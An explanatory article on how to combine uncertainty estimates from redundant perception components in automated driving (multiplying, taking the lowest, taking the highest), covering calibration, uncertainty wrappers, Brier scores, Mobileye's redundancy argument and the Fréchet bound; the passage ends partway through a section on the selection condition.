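# Combining uncertainty estimates from redundant components: multiplying, taking the lowest, taking the highest

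## Redundant components and the uncertainty of their combined answer

A redundant system has several components that do the same job, so the system can keep working if one fails. In a perception system, each component answers the same question, such as which speed limit a sign shows or whether a pedestrian is in the road. A car may carry different sensors, such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). It may run several machine-learning models on one camera image. It may also use one camera and one model repeatedly, since it photographs a sign many times as it approaches. Repeated measurement is attractive because it needs no extra hardware.

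Redundant components are worth combining because they do not all make the same mistakes. Kittler, Hatef and colleagues (1998) pointed out in *On Combining Classifiers* that differently designed classifiers (programs that sort each input into one of a fixed set of classes) do not necessarily misclassify the same inputs when used on the same task. Combining several outputs into one is generally called information fusion. Majority voting is a simple method. Other methods give more weight to the more reliable components, or train a neural network on all the sensor data at once.

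Once outputs have been fused, the system must still determine how far to trust the result. In *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022) give the example of a car that must keep a safe gap from the car ahead. The gap depends on how hard the leading car can brake, which depends on the friction of the road under it. A machine-learning component estimates this friction, and if the estimate is too low, the follower drives too close. They add a small checking unit that compares the probability of this error with a fixed limit. If the probability exceeds the limit, the unit replaces the estimate with the highest friction the leading car could encounter. This fallback is safe, but the resulting gap may be longer than the road requires. In *Design, framework and benchmark of safety monitors for black-box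 classifiers*, Khokhar, Zoppi and colleagues (2026) use the same idea to withhold doubtful classifications, reasoning that the rest of a system can handle a missing output more easily than a wrong one.

A checking unit of this kind needs one uncertainty estimate for the fused output, but each component provides an estimate for its own output. Uncertainty fusion combines these estimates into one, and the rules for doing so give results that differ by large factors.

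### Uncertainty estimates and calibration

An uncertainty estimate, written u, is a component's stated probability that its output for the present input is wrong in a specified way. Certainty is 1 − u. The kind of error must be specified because some errors are harmless. In the friction example, only a friction estimate that is too low endangers anyone. For sign reading, an output is usually counted as wrong if it does not match the sign.

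Uncertainty estimates are calibrated if, among the cases given uncertainty u, a fraction u turn out wrong. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of a classifier that labels ten inputs, each with confidence 0.7. If seven of the labels are right, the classifier is perfectly calibrated on those inputs. A component is overconfident when its stated uncertainty is lower than the observed error rate, and underconfident, or over-conservative, when it is higher.

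Calibration is a property of groups of cases. A component that errs on 8% of all images would be perfectly calibrated if it attached u = 0.08 to every one, but that number would be useless for deciding when to fall back, since a clear image and a foggy one would get the same value. Lane also notes that a component can look well calibrated overall when it is overconfident on one kind of input and underconfident on another at the same stated confidence.

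### How an uncertainty wrapper works

Many classifiers output a confidence score, but these scores are often too high. An uncertainty wrapper is a separate model around the component that gives a more reliable estimate. It treats the component as a black box and bases its estimate on the conditions in which the component operates. *Uncertainty Wrappers for Data-Driven Models* (Kläs and Sembach, 2019) introduced the method, and researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Experimental Software Engineering have developed it since.

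The builders first choose quality factors, which are conditions that make the task harder, such as rain, darkness, a dirty lens or motion blur. A rain sensor may measure one factor and a small neural network another. The builders then run the component on a training set and record the quality factors for every input and whether the output was right. An algorithm uses these records to build a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the factors that sorts the inputs into groups with different error rates. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (Gerber, Jöckel and Kläs, 2022) gives an example in which a pedestrian detector errs in about 28% of all cases. The first question splits the cases into one group with an error rate of 13% and another with 46%. Further questions produce the final groups, called leaves, whose error rates range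 from 5% to 93%.

The builders replace those first error rates with rates counted on fresh data that represent the intended use, because the algorithm shaped the tree to fit the training data. In the wrapper that Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023) built for *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, the tree is at most eight questions deep, and every leaf must hold at least 200 of the fresh cases.

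The last step replaces each leaf's error rate with an upper bound at a chosen confidence level, 0.999 in that study. Suppose a leaf holds 200 cases and the component got all of them right. The observed error rate is zero, but the true rate could still be above zero. The exact binomial bound is the error rate at which 200 successes out of 200 would have a probability of 0.001. That rate is 1 − 0.001^(1/200), or about 0.034, so the wrapper outputs u = 0.034 for every input that lands in this leaf.

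This step makes a wrapper underconfident by design, because its u is an upper bound rather than a best guess. The protection also applies to only one leaf at a time. A tree of depth eight can have up to 256 leaves, and if each bound has a one in a thousand chance of being too low, the chance that at least one is too low can reach about a quarter.

The leaves cover only conditions for which the builders had data, so a second part of the wrapper checks whether the component is operating where its builders intended. Kläs and Jöckel's *Managing Uncertainty for Data-Driven Components* illustrates both parts with a component that reads a 50 km/h sign. At a confidence level of 99.99%, the uncertainty is below 0.2% in dry weather in Mannheim and below 1.7% in heavy rain at the same spot. At coordinates in New York, outside the intended area, the bound rises to 100% because the wrapper's designers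 assume that no output is correct there.

The tree's uncertainty estimate can also jump after a tiny change in input. In Gerber and colleagues' example, a pedestrian at a distance of 11.450 gets an uncertainty of 16% and one at 11.451 gets 43%, with everything else unchanged. A more important limitation for fusion is that the standard wrapper estimates uncertainty for each input without using earlier ones, so ten photographs of one sign yield ten separate values of u.

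### Three rules for combining the estimates

Groß and colleagues set out three simple ways to turn such values into one:

- Naive fusion multiplies them: u = Πuᵢ = u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ.
- Opportune fusion takes the lowest: u = min(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).
- Worst-case fusion takes the highest: u = max(u₁, u₂, …, uₙ).

Suppose three components read the same sign with uncertainties of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20. Naive fusion gives 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.20 = 0.001, opportune fusion gives 0.05 and worst-case fusion gives 0.20. If the car falls back whenever the fused uncertainty exceeds 0.01, it accepts the reading under the naive rule and rejects it under the other two. With a limit of 0.10, it falls back only under the worst-case rule.

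For any set of probabilities, product ≤ minimum ≤ mean ≤ maximum, an ordering that Kittler and colleagues use in their derivations. The product cannot exceed its smallest factor because multiplying by a number no greater than one never raises a value, and the mean always lies between the minimum and the maximum. In the example, the mean is about 0.117. The gap between the product and the other three widens quickly as components are added. Ten frames with u = 0.10 each give a product of one in ten billion, while the minimum, mean and maximum all stay at 0.10.

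Groß and colleagues identify a weakness in each rule. Multiplying the uncertainties requires independent failures, meaning that one component's failure does not change the probability that another fails. Taking the lowest uncertainty is valid only if the single estimates are never overconfident. Taking the highest tends to be so cautious that it loses the benefit of combining the components.

### Four different ways to be wrong

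A fused estimate must specify which event it gives the probability of. With three components, there are at least four possible events: all three are wrong, the one whose output the system selects is wrong, a majority are wrong, or at least one is wrong. The table gives the probability of each event in the example, assuming that the single estimates are calibrated and that the system selects the component with u = 0.05. The right-hand column assumes that failures overlap as much as possible, so that whenever a better component fails, every worse one fails too.

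| Event | Independent failures | Fully overlapping failures |
|---|---|---|
| All three are wrong | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| The selected component is wrong | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A majority is wrong | 0.033 | 0.10 |
| At least one is wrong | 0.316 | 0.20 |

Naive fusion gives the probability that all three components are wrong, provided that they fail independently. Opportune fusion gives the probability that the selected component is wrong, and dependence makes no difference to it. Worst-case fusion matches the probability of at least one error only when failures overlap completely, and under independence it is too low even for that. None of the rules matches the majority row in either column, although majority voting is among the commonest ways of fusing outputs. (With more than two possible answers the majority figures are ceilings, because two wrong components may contradict each other and fail to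 outvote the right one.)

How a system uses its components determines which event matters. Suppose a car brakes if any one of three detectors reports an obstacle. It misses a real obstacle only if all three detectors miss it, but it brakes unnecessarily if even one gives a false report. The probabilities of these two errors therefore have to be calculated differently.

Whether the outputs agree also matters. If all three components report the same sign, they are either all right or all wrong, so the four events coincide. For a question with two possible answers and independent failures, the probability that a unanimous answer is wrong is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.684), or about 0.0015, which is close to the naive figure. Here 0.684 is the probability that all three are right. If the components disagree, at least one is wrong, whatever the three values of u were.

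Much of the disagreement about which rule to use depends on which of these events people mean. Groß and colleagues call the product a "joint uncertainty", which most naturally means the probability that every component is wrong, but they combine the outputs by majority vote in their traffic-sign experiment.

### "Min" and "max" in the older literature

Kittler and colleagues also discuss a product rule, a min rule and a max rule, whose names make them easy to confuse with the rules here. Theirs act on the probability of a class and are used to choose an answer. When classes are equally common, their min rule finds, for each class, the lowest probability that any classifier assigns to it, then picks the class for which this value is greatest. The max rule does the same with the highest probabilities.

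A high probability for the chosen class means a low probability of error, so the minimum probability corresponds to the maximum uncertainty, and vice versa. In the example, the components assign probabilities of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 to the sign they report. The minimum, 0.80, leaves an uncertainty of 0.20, which is the worst-case result. The maximum, 0.95, leaves 0.05, which is the opportune result. The product, 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.684, is the probability that all three components are right if they are independent. Subtracting it from one gives 0.316, whereas naive fusion gives 0.001. Evidence that the "min rule" or the "product rule" chooses classes well is therefore not evidence for opportune or naive fusion.

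### Scoring the estimates

Researchers compare uncertainty estimates mainly by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes. If u is the stated probability that an output is wrong, and y is 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right, the score is the average of (u − y)². It runs from 0 to 1, and lower is better (Hebling Vieira, 2026, *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification*). A component that gives u = 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the sum if its output is right and 0.9025 if it is wrong.

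A single score mixes several qualities, and a short calculation separates them. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets it out group by group. Take all cases that received the same u, and let q be the fraction of them that were wrong. Their average score is

q(1 − u)² + (1 − q)u² = (u − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (u − q)² is the calibration error of the group. The term q(1 − q) remains even if u is exactly right, because nobody can say which cases in the group will fail. Now let e be the overall error rate and w the share of all cases that fall in a group. Summing over the groups gives

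Brier score = e(1 − e) − Σw(q − e)² + Σw(u − q)²,

or variance − resolution + unreliability. Variance depends only on how often the outputs are wrong. Information fusion can reduce it by improving the outputs, but a rule for combining uncertainties cannot touch it. Resolution measures how well the estimates separate easy cases from hard ones, and more of it is better. The Fraunhofer researchers prefer to report unspecificity, which is variance minus resolution, so that lower is better for every component of the score. Other authors use other names, and in *Calibration in Context* (2026) the variance term is called "uncertainty", which has nothing to do with u.

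Suppose half of all images are clear, with an error rate of 2%, and half are rainy, with an error rate of 18%. The overall error rate is 10%, so the variance is 0.09. Resolution is 0.0064, which leaves an unspecificity of 0.0836. If a wrapper gives u = 0.05 for clear images and 0.10 for rainy ones, it is underconfident on the clear images and overconfident on the rainy ones. The clear images contribute 0.00045 to unreliability and the rainy ones 0.0032. Adding these to the unspecificity gives a Brier score of 0.08725.

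The overconfidence component is the part of unreliability that comes from groups with u below q. Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Wrapper in the medical domain*, report it separately because they regard underestimated error as the more serious fault, and the overall score can conceal it. For example, when Gerber and colleagues averaged many trees to smooth the abrupt jumps in their pedestrian wrapper, the Brier score improved slightly, from 0.122 to 0.119, but the overconfidence component rose from less than one millionth to 0.059.

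Squaring also favours some fusion rules over others. If a majority vote fuses the outputs of the three components in the earlier example and has a true error probability of 0.033, the naive estimate of 0.001 is 33 times too low but adds only about 0.001 to unreliability. The worst-case estimate of 0.20 is six times too high and adds about 0.028, about 27 times as much. This happens because the score depends on absolute distance, and when errors are rare an estimate can be much further above the true rate than below it. The order reverses on the overconfidence component, where worst-case fusion scores zero in this example and naive fusion does not.

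## The case for multiplying the estimates

The main argument for multiplying comes from self-driving cars, where acceptable failure rates are too low to measure directly. A human driver in the United States has a fatal accident about once in a million hours. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) assumes that society would accept machines only at a rate a thousand times lower, one fatality in 10⁹ hours. Checking that rate would take more than 10⁹ hours of driving, roughly what 3.3 million American cars do in a year. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) sets an easier goal of 10⁶ or 10⁷ hours between collisions, but checking it would still take an enormous test.

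Redundancy offers a way around the problem. Suppose a camera system fails dangerously once in 10⁴ hours, and a separate system using radar and lidar fails equally often. If the failures are independent, the probability that both fail in the same hour is 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁸, or once in 10⁸ hours. Weast (2020) made this calculation for the chipmaker Intel in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach to Safe and Scalable Automated Vehicles*, and estimated that 100 cars could demonstrate the 10⁴-hour rate in a few months. Weast called the combined system 10,000 times safer than a human driver, but the paper's figure of one injury accident in 50,000 hours gives a factor of 2,000.

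### How much testing redundancy saves

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test …*, worked out the saving in general. If a system fails with probability p in each trial, it gets through N trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)^N. To rule out a failure rate of p or more at confidence 1 − α, testers need enough trials to push that probability down to α:

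(1 − p)^N ≤ α, so N ≥ −ln(α)/p, approximately, when p is small.

The numerator is about 3 for α = 5% and about 9.2 for α = 0.01%. So even a test with no failures has to run at least three times as long as the average interval between the failures it is meant to rule out.

If the single system is replaced with n independent channels that fail together with probability p, each channel may fail with probability p^(1/n), which is much larger than p. Testing one channel then takes only about −ln(α)/p^(1/n) trials. Because each of the n tests could give a misleading result, Gottschalk and colleagues divide α by n. This slightly increases the number of trials per channel and brings the total to −n ln(α/n)/p^(1/n).

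The worked example uses German roads in 2019, where average human drivers covered at least 250 million kilometres for each death they caused. The optimistic case requires a self-driving car to be ten times safer and allows perception errors to account for half of the remaining risk. That gives p = 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per kilometre. With one camera frame for every ten metres, a direct test at α = 5% needs 1.5 trillion labelled frames. At five minutes a frame and the German minimum wage, labelling them would cost about €1.16 trillion, a third of Germany's annual economic output. Pessimistic assumptions raise the number of frames to 23,000 trillion.

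Two independent channels cut the optimistic figure by a factor of 28,712, to 52.2 million frames. Three cut it by about 713,000, to 2.1 million. (Gottschalk and colleagues give 974,672 for three channels, but that number leaves out the surcharge for running three tests.)

These factors treat a kilometre as one trial. If each frame counted as a trial, the two-channel saving would be ten times larger, because independent channels are less likely to fail in the same frame than in the same kilometre. Anyone who multiplies failure rates therefore has to decide how close together two failures must be to count as a joint failure.

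Gottschalk and colleagues set out the argument to question it. If the failures of two equally reliable channels have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is about p² + ρp, where p is now the failure probability of one channel. A correlation of 0.01 reduces the saving from 28,712 to about 41 and raises the requirement to 36.9 billion frames. Gottschalk and colleagues show that checking whether the correlation is low enough would take about as much data as the direct test it was meant to replace, and the correlations they measured between image classifiers were far above 0.01. The belief in independence therefore has to rest on how the channels are built.

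### Mobileye's separate subsystems

Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, designs them around this argument. In its current account of its safety methodology, it describes one subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses lidar and radar, and states that the probability of both missing a critical object is the product of their individual probabilities. It also varies the algorithms inside each subsystem. For instance, one camera algorithm finds vehicles by recognising patterns in a single image, and another by triangulating between several cameras.

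The common practice is instead to merge all the sensors into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* objects that merged sensors are complementary rather than redundant, since the single model relies on all of them. Mobileye gives each channel the whole task, and has built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. According to the company, validating each channel takes tens of thousands of hours of data, whereas a merged system would need hundreds of millions after every software update. Those figures fit the formula above. For a target of one failure in 10⁸ hours at α = 5%, a direct test takes 300 million hours, while testing two channels separately takes about 37,000 hours each.

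In Mobileye's *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020), the company's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, likens the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely they are to crash at the same moment. The Edge AI and Vision Alliance's *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale* gives the answer as, in all likelihood, the product of the two probabilities. The comparison works well for software faults, since the phones run different code by different programmers, but less well for physical events that affect both phones at once because they are in the same pocket.

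With two channels, multiplying their miss probabilities gives the probability of a missed object only if either channel alone can make the car react, and then false alarms nearly double. A majority vote among three channels avoids this problem. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz point out in their 2024 presentation, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, that if each of three independent channels errs with probability at most ε, the vote errs with probability of order ε².

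Voting needs a yes-or-no question, and many driving questions, such as where the lane runs, don't have a yes-or-no answer. For these, Mobileye uses a "primary" system that proposes an answer, a "guardian" that checks it, and a "fallback" that supplies another if the guardian rejects the first. The final answer can be wrong only if at least two of the three fail. This can happen if the guardian accepts a bad proposal, or if it rejects a proposal, rightly or wrongly, and the fallback is also wrong. If all three fail independently with probability ε, the probability of a wrong final answer is 3ε² − 2ε³, the same as for a majority vote. If ε is one in a thousand, that is about three in a million.

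Other carmakers use redundancy without drawing the same conclusion about single channels. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) describes BMW's Personal Pilot L3, which computes safety constraints separately from each sensor channel and switches to a safe fallback trajectory if the car violates two or more of them. The framework still requires every channel to keep its original level of integrity, which is how rigorously engineers must build a safety-relevant part.

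### Errors that are only roughly independent

Complete independence is more than the argument needs. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call two errors r₁ and r₂ "one side c-approximate independent" if

P(r₁ and r₂) ≤ c × P(r₁) × P(r₂).

With c = 1, the errors coincide no more often than independent errors would. With c = 5, they may coincide up to five times as often. The condition sets only an upper limit because errors that coincide less often than chance do no harm.

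They apply it to three subsystems that vote on whether a situation is dangerous, and they distinguish two kinds of error. A miss is a dangerous situation that the system judges safe, and a ghost is a safe situation that it judges dangerous. Ghosts matter because braking hard for no reason at high speed can cause a rear-end collision. The vote produces a miss only when at least two subsystems miss. If each subsystem makes each kind of error with probability at most p, the probability that both subsystems in a given pair miss is at most cp². There are three pairs, so the probability that the vote produces a miss is at most 3cp². The same bound holds for ghosts, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp².

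Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that a target of 10⁻⁹ requires on the order of 10⁵ test examples for each subsystem instead of 10⁹. Taken literally, that figure implies p = 10⁻⁵, which meets the target only if c is below about 1.7. But a strength of the argument is that larger values of c require relatively little extra testing, because the required p is inversely proportional to the square root of c. Going from c = 1 to c = 100 multiplies the test data by ten, which is still hundreds of times less than a direct test needs.

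A given c allows less correlation when single failures are rarer, so how generous c = 100 is depends on p. At p = 10⁻⁵, a correlation of 0.01, which most people would call negligible, corresponds to c ≈ 1,000.

Bad weather can affect several sensors at once, which is an obvious objection to multiplying the estimates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that fog, heavy rain and snow impair both cameras and lidar, but reply that the errors are of different kinds. In fog, a camera may miss an object, while lidar may detect a ghost because its pulses bounce off particles in the air. Since the definition compares misses only with misses and ghosts only with ghosts, a shared cause need not produce a joint error. Radar works well in bad weather, and the irrelevant metal objects that can mislead it rarely affect a camera. If several sensors do report ghosts in the same fog, the researchers argue,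 the car would already be driving slowly because its sensors were impaired, so an unnecessary emergency stop would do little harm.

The reply is ingenious, and it shows why missed objects and false detections need separate uncertainty estimates. But it is based on how sensors work, not on failure counts. Fog also weakens the returning lidar pulse, so both sensors may miss a distant pedestrian.

### From average rates to estimates for one input

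The argument so far concerns average failure rates, but naive fusion multiplies uncertainty estimates for the current input, and this difference helps it. Suppose there is fog 10% of the time, and each of two sensors fails in 1% of clear cases and 50% of foggy ones. Each sensor then fails in 5.9% of all cases, and squaring that rate gives a joint failure rate of 0.35%. If the sensors fail independently within each kind of weather, the true joint rate is 2.51%, about seven times as high.

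Now suppose each component's estimate is u = 0.01 in clear weather and u = 0.50 in fog. The products are 0.0001 and 0.25, and both are exactly right. Fog makes the two sensors' failures dependent when averaged over all weather, but the product is still correct if both estimates account for fog. An uncertainty wrapper does this if fog is one of its quality factors. Naive fusion therefore requires independence only among cases with the same estimates, which is a weaker condition than overall independence.

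The defence covers only shared causes of error that the estimates reflect. A sticker on a sign, or an unusual design absent from the training data, may mislead every component even when all the measured conditions look perfect. The problem is worst for successive frames from one camera. None of Mobileye's reasons for expecting independence applies to them, because they pass through the same lens and the same model, and a sticker in one frame is still there in the frames that follow.

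### What the product estimates

As the probability that every component is wrong, the product suits a system that works as long as at least one component does. Gottschalk and colleagues treat this as a special case of a k-out-of-n system, which works if at least k of its n components do. If each component fails independently with probability p, such a system works with probability

Σ C(n, j)(1 − p)^j p^(n − j), summed from j = k to n,

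where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j components out of n. For k = 1 the probability of failure is pⁿ, the naive product. A larger k suppresses more false detections at the price of more misses.

A majority vote of three is a 2-out-of-3 system. Its error probability of 0.033 in the running example is the sum of four cases, three with exactly two components wrong and one with all three wrong:

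(0.10 × 0.05 × 0.80) + (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.20) + (0.90 × 0.05 × 0.20) + 0.001 = 0.033.

The naive product is only the last term, 0.001. The gap widens with more components. With ten independent frames at u = 0.10 each, the probability that at least six are wrong is about 0.00015, more than a million times the product. A system that votes on its outputs but multiplies all its uncertainties therefore underestimates its chance of error. Mobileye's formula for a vote of three avoids this mistake by using ε² rather than ε³.

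### When all the components agree

The product does better after the outputs are in and turn out to be unanimous. Take a question with two possible answers that are equally common, and two components that each err with probability 0.3, independently once the true answer is fixed. In 100 cases, both are right in 49, both are wrong in 9, and they disagree in 42. If they agree, the 42 drop out, and 9 of the remaining 58 answers are wrong. The uncertainty is 0.155, where naive fusion gives 0.09. For any number of components, Bayes' theorem gives

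P(wrong | all agree) = Πuᵢ / (Πuᵢ + Π(1 − uᵢ)).

When every u is small, the denominator is close to one and the formula nearly reduces to the product. If two components agree and each has u = 0.01, the true uncertainty is 0.000102 and the product is 0.0001. Naive fusion is therefore a very close approximation for reliable, independent components that agree, which is the best justification for applying it to single inputs.

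Multiplying the estimates gives the wrong result for weak components. In a two-answer problem, a component with u = 0.5 is guessing, so its agreement should not change the combined uncertainty. The Bayesian formula leaves that uncertainty unchanged, but multiplying by u halves it. The correct calculation multiplies the odds of error, u/(1 − u), which equal one for a guess. Multiplying the probabilities instead lets a designer lower the estimated uncertainty by adding useless components.

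With more than two possible answers, agreement can be stronger evidence than the product indicates, because two wrong components agree only if they give the same wrong answer. Suppose there are m equally common answers and errors are spread evenly over the m − 1 wrong ones. Then, for n components, Πuᵢ becomes Πuᵢ/(m − 1)^(n − 1) in both the numerator and the denominator of the formula. The table compares the results for two agreeing components with the same u.

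| u of each component | Naive product | True uncertainty, 2 answers | True uncertainty, 11 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.012 | 0.0012 |
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.155 | 0.018 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.091 |
| 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.69 | 0.18 |

With eleven answers, the product overstates the uncertainty in every row. Real errors are less evenly spread across the wrong answers, since a blurred 30 is more likely to be misread as an 80 than as a stop sign. If every error falls on the same wrong answer, the two-answer column applies again.

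The naive estimate can be too low when the components disagree. Suppose that in the running example the components with u = 0.10 and u = 0.05 report an obstacle and the one with u = 0.20 reports a clear road. If the two answers are equally common and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong with probability 0.004/(0.004 + 0.171), or about 0.023. The naive estimate is still 0.001, because the product does not depend on what the components reported.

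### The product rule and its sensitivity to error

The Bayesian formula is a special case of the product rule that Kittler and colleagues derived for choosing between classes. They begin with the probability of a class given the measurements of all R classifiers. By Bayes' theorem it is proportional to the class's prior probability (how common the class is) times the probability of obtaining all those measurements from that class. That last quantity is hard to estimate, so they assume that the measurements are independent once the class is fixed. It then splits into one factor for each classifier. Applying Bayes' theorem again to each factor gives

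P(class | all measurements) ∝ P(class)^−(R − 1) × Π P(class | measurementᵢ).

The term with the negative exponent stops the prior from being counted R times. Suppose nine in ten signs on a road show 50, and glare keeps two components from reading a sign. Both output 50 with u = 0.10, based only on how common 50 is. Naive fusion gives an uncertainty of 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.01. The product rule gives 0.9 × 0.9/0.9 = 0.9 for 50 and 0.1 × 0.1/0.1 = 0.1 for all other signs together. The uncertainty therefore stays at 0.10, which is correct because neither component has added any information to the prior.

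Kittler and colleagues conceded that many readers would find conditional independence unrealistic, but argued that it holds in some applications and is a workable approximation in many others, much as engineers use the bell curve for data that do not quite follow it. They added that practitioners already used combination rules that depend on this assumption, perhaps without knowing it.

They also tested the assumption in a system that verified the identity of 37 people from frontal face, profile and voice. Correlations between the three kinds of measurement were considerably weaker than correlations within each, and they judged that the assumption held on the whole. This is encouraging for physically different sensors, but the test compared the raw measurements, not the errors that classifiers make with them.

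The product rule still performed poorly. In the identity test, its error rate was 1.4%, no better than voice alone, while a sum rule, which in effect averages the class probabilities, reached 0.7%. On handwritten digits, the product rule was right in 84.69% of cases, worse than any of the four classifiers it combined. The sum rule was right in 98.05%. If one classifier gives the correct digit a probability of zero, the product is zero however high the other classifiers' probabilities are, and one of the four did this repeatedly.

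These results concern the choice of a class, so they are not direct evidence against naive fusion. But Kittler and colleagues' explanation also applies to naive fusion, because it is about multiplication itself. If each estimated probability is the true value Pᵢ plus a small error eᵢ, the product is off by a factor of about 1 + Σ(eᵢ/Pᵢ), and the sum by a factor of 1 + Σeᵢ/ΣPᵢ. In the product, each error is divided by its own probability, so an error in a small probability has a large effect.

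Good components have small uncertainties, so naive fusion, which multiplies them, is very sensitive to small errors in the estimates. If estimates of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 are each too low by 0.02, their mean is 15% too low, but their product is 46% too low. If the estimates for ten frames are each half what they should be, their product is 1/1,024 of the correct value, even if the failures are independent.

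Multiplying compounds overestimates as well as underestimates. This favours naive fusion when the estimates come from uncertainty wrappers, because those estimates are upper bounds. If two components each fail in 5% of cases and each has an uncertainty estimate of u = 0.10, the product is 0.01. That is four times the probability that both fail if their failures are independent, and it is still high enough to cover the true joint failure probability if the failures have a correlation of up to about 0.16.

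## The case for taking the lowest estimate

Opportune fusion uses only one of the estimates, so small errors in several of them cannot compound as they do in a product. It also needs no assumption about how the components' failures are related. Its appeal is clearest when conditions impair one component more than another, as when fog leaves a radar with u = 0.02 and a camera with u = 0.40. Opportune fusion gives 0.02, while worst-case fusion gives 0.40, even though the camera's difficulty is no reason to trust the radar less. The same reasoning applies to successive frames from one camera. A sign fills more pixels as the car approaches, and Groß and colleagues found that misclassifications became rarer along the approach, so a doubtful reading from far away should not count against a clear one from close up.

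The gain can be large even if no component is better overall. Suppose it is foggy 10% of the time. A camera errs in 1% of clear cases and 40% of foggy ones, and a radar errs in 5% of both, so each is wrong about 5% of the time. A system that always uses the reading with the lower uncertainty u uses the camera in clear weather and the radar in fog, and errs in only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 1.4% of cases.

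This method, called dynamic classifier selection, outputs the answer of the classifier with the lowest error probability for the current input. Kittler and colleagues' max rule chooses the same answer when classes are equally common.

Selection helps less if the components have the same weak spots. If all the radar's errors fell in fog, it would still err 5% of the time overall but would be wrong in half of all foggy cases. Selection would then give an error rate of 4%. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2014) build their worst case for a reactor's protection system on this possibility in *A conservative bound for the probability of failure*. One of the system's two channels contains software whose failure rate is known only on average, so they assign the software's failures first to the situations where the other channel is most likely to fail.

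### The Fréchet bound

The main formal argument for opportune fusion is a bound named after the mathematician Maurice Fréchet. It limits the probability that all n components are wrong, given only their individual error probabilities:

max(0, Σuᵢ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all wrong) ≤ min(u₁, …, uₙ).

The probability that all the components are wrong cannot exceed any single uᵢ, because component i is wrong whenever all of them are. The lowest uᵢ is therefore an upper limit on that probability.

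The probability that at least one component is right is at most the sum of the individual probabilities of being right, Σ(1 − uᵢ) = n − Σuᵢ. The probability that all are wrong therefore has a lower limit of 1 − (n − Σuᵢ) = Σuᵢ − (n − 1). *Generalized Logical Operations among Conditional Events* (2018) reaches the same limit by adding one event at a time, since an event of probability x can lower the joint probability by at most 1 − x.

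The joint probability reaches the upper limit when the failures are nested, meaning they overlap fully as described earlier. This happens, for example, if a single random number between 0 and 1 determines every failure, with component i failing when the number is below uᵢ. All the components then fail exactly when the number is below the lowest u. This arrangement works for any set of individual probabilities, so nobody can prove a tighter upper limit from those probabilities alone.

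In the running example, the uncertainties of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.20 sum to 0.35. The probability that all three components are wrong lies between 0 and 0.05, with a lower limit of zero because 0.35 − 2 is negative. The naive estimate of 0.001 is within this range, but the true value could be 50 times as high. Opportune fusion gives the top of the range, so it is the cautious rule for this event if the individual estimates are correct. The probability cannot reach the worst-case estimate of 0.20 under any dependence between the components.

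Safety engineers also use the lowest estimate as a ceiling. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2000), in *Assessing the Reliability of Diverse Fault-Tolerant Systems*, consider a system that works if either of its two channels works. The channels fail on demand with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.0005, so the system's failure probability must lie between 0 and 0.0005. Multiplying gives 0.0000005. They first treat every value in the range as equally likely, then suppose that in 10,000 test demands one channel fails ten times and the better one five times. If none of these failures coincide, the median estimate for the system falls to 0.00005. If all five of the better channel's failures coincide with failures of the other, it rises to 0.00044, close to the ceiling.

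Some real components come close to nested failure. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran pairs of AI agents in which one handed its work to the other. When both agents used the same language model, both failed on 90% of the tasks that at least one failed. Each agent had a reported failure rate of about 39%, which implies that both failed on about 37% of tasks. Taking the lowest estimate would put that figure at 39%, slightly too high, and multiplying would put it at 15%.

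### The selection condition

The upper limit still holds if the estimates are too high, as those of uncertainty wrappers usually are, but it can fail if they are too low. Groß and colleagues therefore call opportune fusion valid only if the estimates are never overconfident, and they warn that the rule picks overconfident estimates more often than others.

That condition is stronger than average calibration. Take the earlier camera that errs on 2% of clear images and 18% of rainy ones, with equal numbers of each. If its wrapper does not measure rain, it gives u = 0.10 every time and is perfectly calibrated. Now add a second component whose wrapper does measure rain and correctly gives 0.05 in clear weather and 0.30 in rain. The results are:

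| Weather | Camera's u | Second component's u | Opportune estimate | True error rate of the selected component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Rain | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

Both components are calibrated, but the rule uses the camera's estimate only in rain, when that estimate is too low. If the failures are nested, both components are wrong in 18% of rainy cases, so 0.10 is too low even for the probability that both are wrong. The Fréchet bound still holds because it applies to the error probabilities in the present situation, and the camera's error probability in rain is 0.18.

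An estimate must therefore remain right given that it was the lowest:

P(component i is wrong | uᵢ = u, and uᵢ is the lowest) ≤ u.

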